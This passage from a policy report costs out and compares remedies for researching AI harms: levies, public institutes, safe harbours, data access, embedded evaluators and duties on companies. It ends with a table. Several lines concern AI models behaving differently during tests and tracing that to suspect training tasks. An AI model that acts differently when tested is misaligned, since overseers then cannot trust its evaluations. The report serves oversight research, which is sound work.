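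Investigators would need Google's documents to find out whether OpenAI's decisions hurried Google. An evaluator inside OpenAI could read what its managers expected Google to do, but couldn't see how Google responded. A parliamentary inquiry or a regulator with power over both companies could demand documents and question the people involved, while keeping each company's plans secret from the other. Ten investigators working for a year would cost at least $1.5 million.

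Governments could make later inquiries easier, at little expense, by requiring companies to record every change to a launch date or testing plan, and the reason for it, when they make the change. Managers might still avoid writing down an embarrassing reason, and even honest managers can't be sure when they would have launched if their rival had waited.

### Combining the remedies

Together, these studies would cost about $6 million, a small share of a $100 million annual levy. But without other remedies, the money spent on some of them would be wasted.

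A levy works especially well with a right of access to data. For emotional dependence, the levy could pay for the six-month trial, and the right of access could let researchers study OpenAI's records on its most attached users. If participants agreed, researchers could also link the trial results to participants' ChatGPT records instead of relying on their memories. The levy should pay researchers through an independent fund so that they still qualify for access under European law.

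For medical advice, a grant could pay the doctors while a safe harbour protected the researchers' accounts. For energy, a company's duty to publish would be of little use unless an auditor checked the figures. For behaviour during tests, an evaluator could identify the suspicious training tasks, and a regulator could then order the company to retrain a small model without them.

It usually makes sense to start with the cheapest and least intrusive study. A government could spend $44,000 on grading chatbots' medical answers before asking anyone to read patients' private conversations. If the answers were consistently good, it might not need the conversations. It should still make companies keep their records from the start.

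In the table, a "sufficient" remedy could provide a useful answer to the main question by itself, even if some details stayed unknown. A "helpful" remedy would supply part of the answer, and a "useless" one would add little or nothing.

| Remedy | Medical advice | Emotional dependence | Energy and water | Behaviour during tests | Hurried releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy or grant | Sufficient: pays doctors to grade answers | Helpful: pays for a trial, but can't buy records | Helpful: pays to measure open models | Helpful: pays for tests of public models | Helpful: pays for a timeline |
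| Computing power | Useless: the main cost is doctors' time | Useless: a trial needs people | Helpful: provides chips to measure | Helpful: runs experiments on open models | Useless: there is nothing to compute |
| Public institute | Sufficient: can hire doctors and test each release | Helpful: can run a long trial | Helpful: can design a standard method | Helpful: can test unreleased models | Helpful: knows how long it had to test each model |
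| Prize or bounty | Helpful: rewards people who find dangerous answers | Useless: few teams can fund a long trial themselves | Useless: contestants can't read the meters | Helpful: rewards better detection methods | Useless: contestants can't see the documents |
| Safe harbour | Helpful: lets researchers pose as patients in crisis | Helpful: lets researchers pose as dependent users | Useless: the figures are private | Helpful: allows attempts to provoke misbehaviour | Useless: it protects product testing only |
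| Right of access to user data | Helpful: shows what patients really ask | Helpful: finds the rare, most attached users | Useless: conversations contain no meter readings | Helpful: allows comparison with real use | Useless: conversations don't explain launches |
| Embedded evaluator | Helpful: can check the company's own tests | Helpful: can read unpublished studies | Helpful: can check the measurements | Sufficient: can compare tests, training and real work, if the contract allows | Helpful: can read one company's plans |
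| Duty on the company | Helpful: makes it look for harm in its own records | Helpful: makes it compare versions on volunteers | Sufficient: makes it publish figures that auditors can check | Helpful: makes it retrain without suspect tasks | Helpful: makes it record why plans changed |
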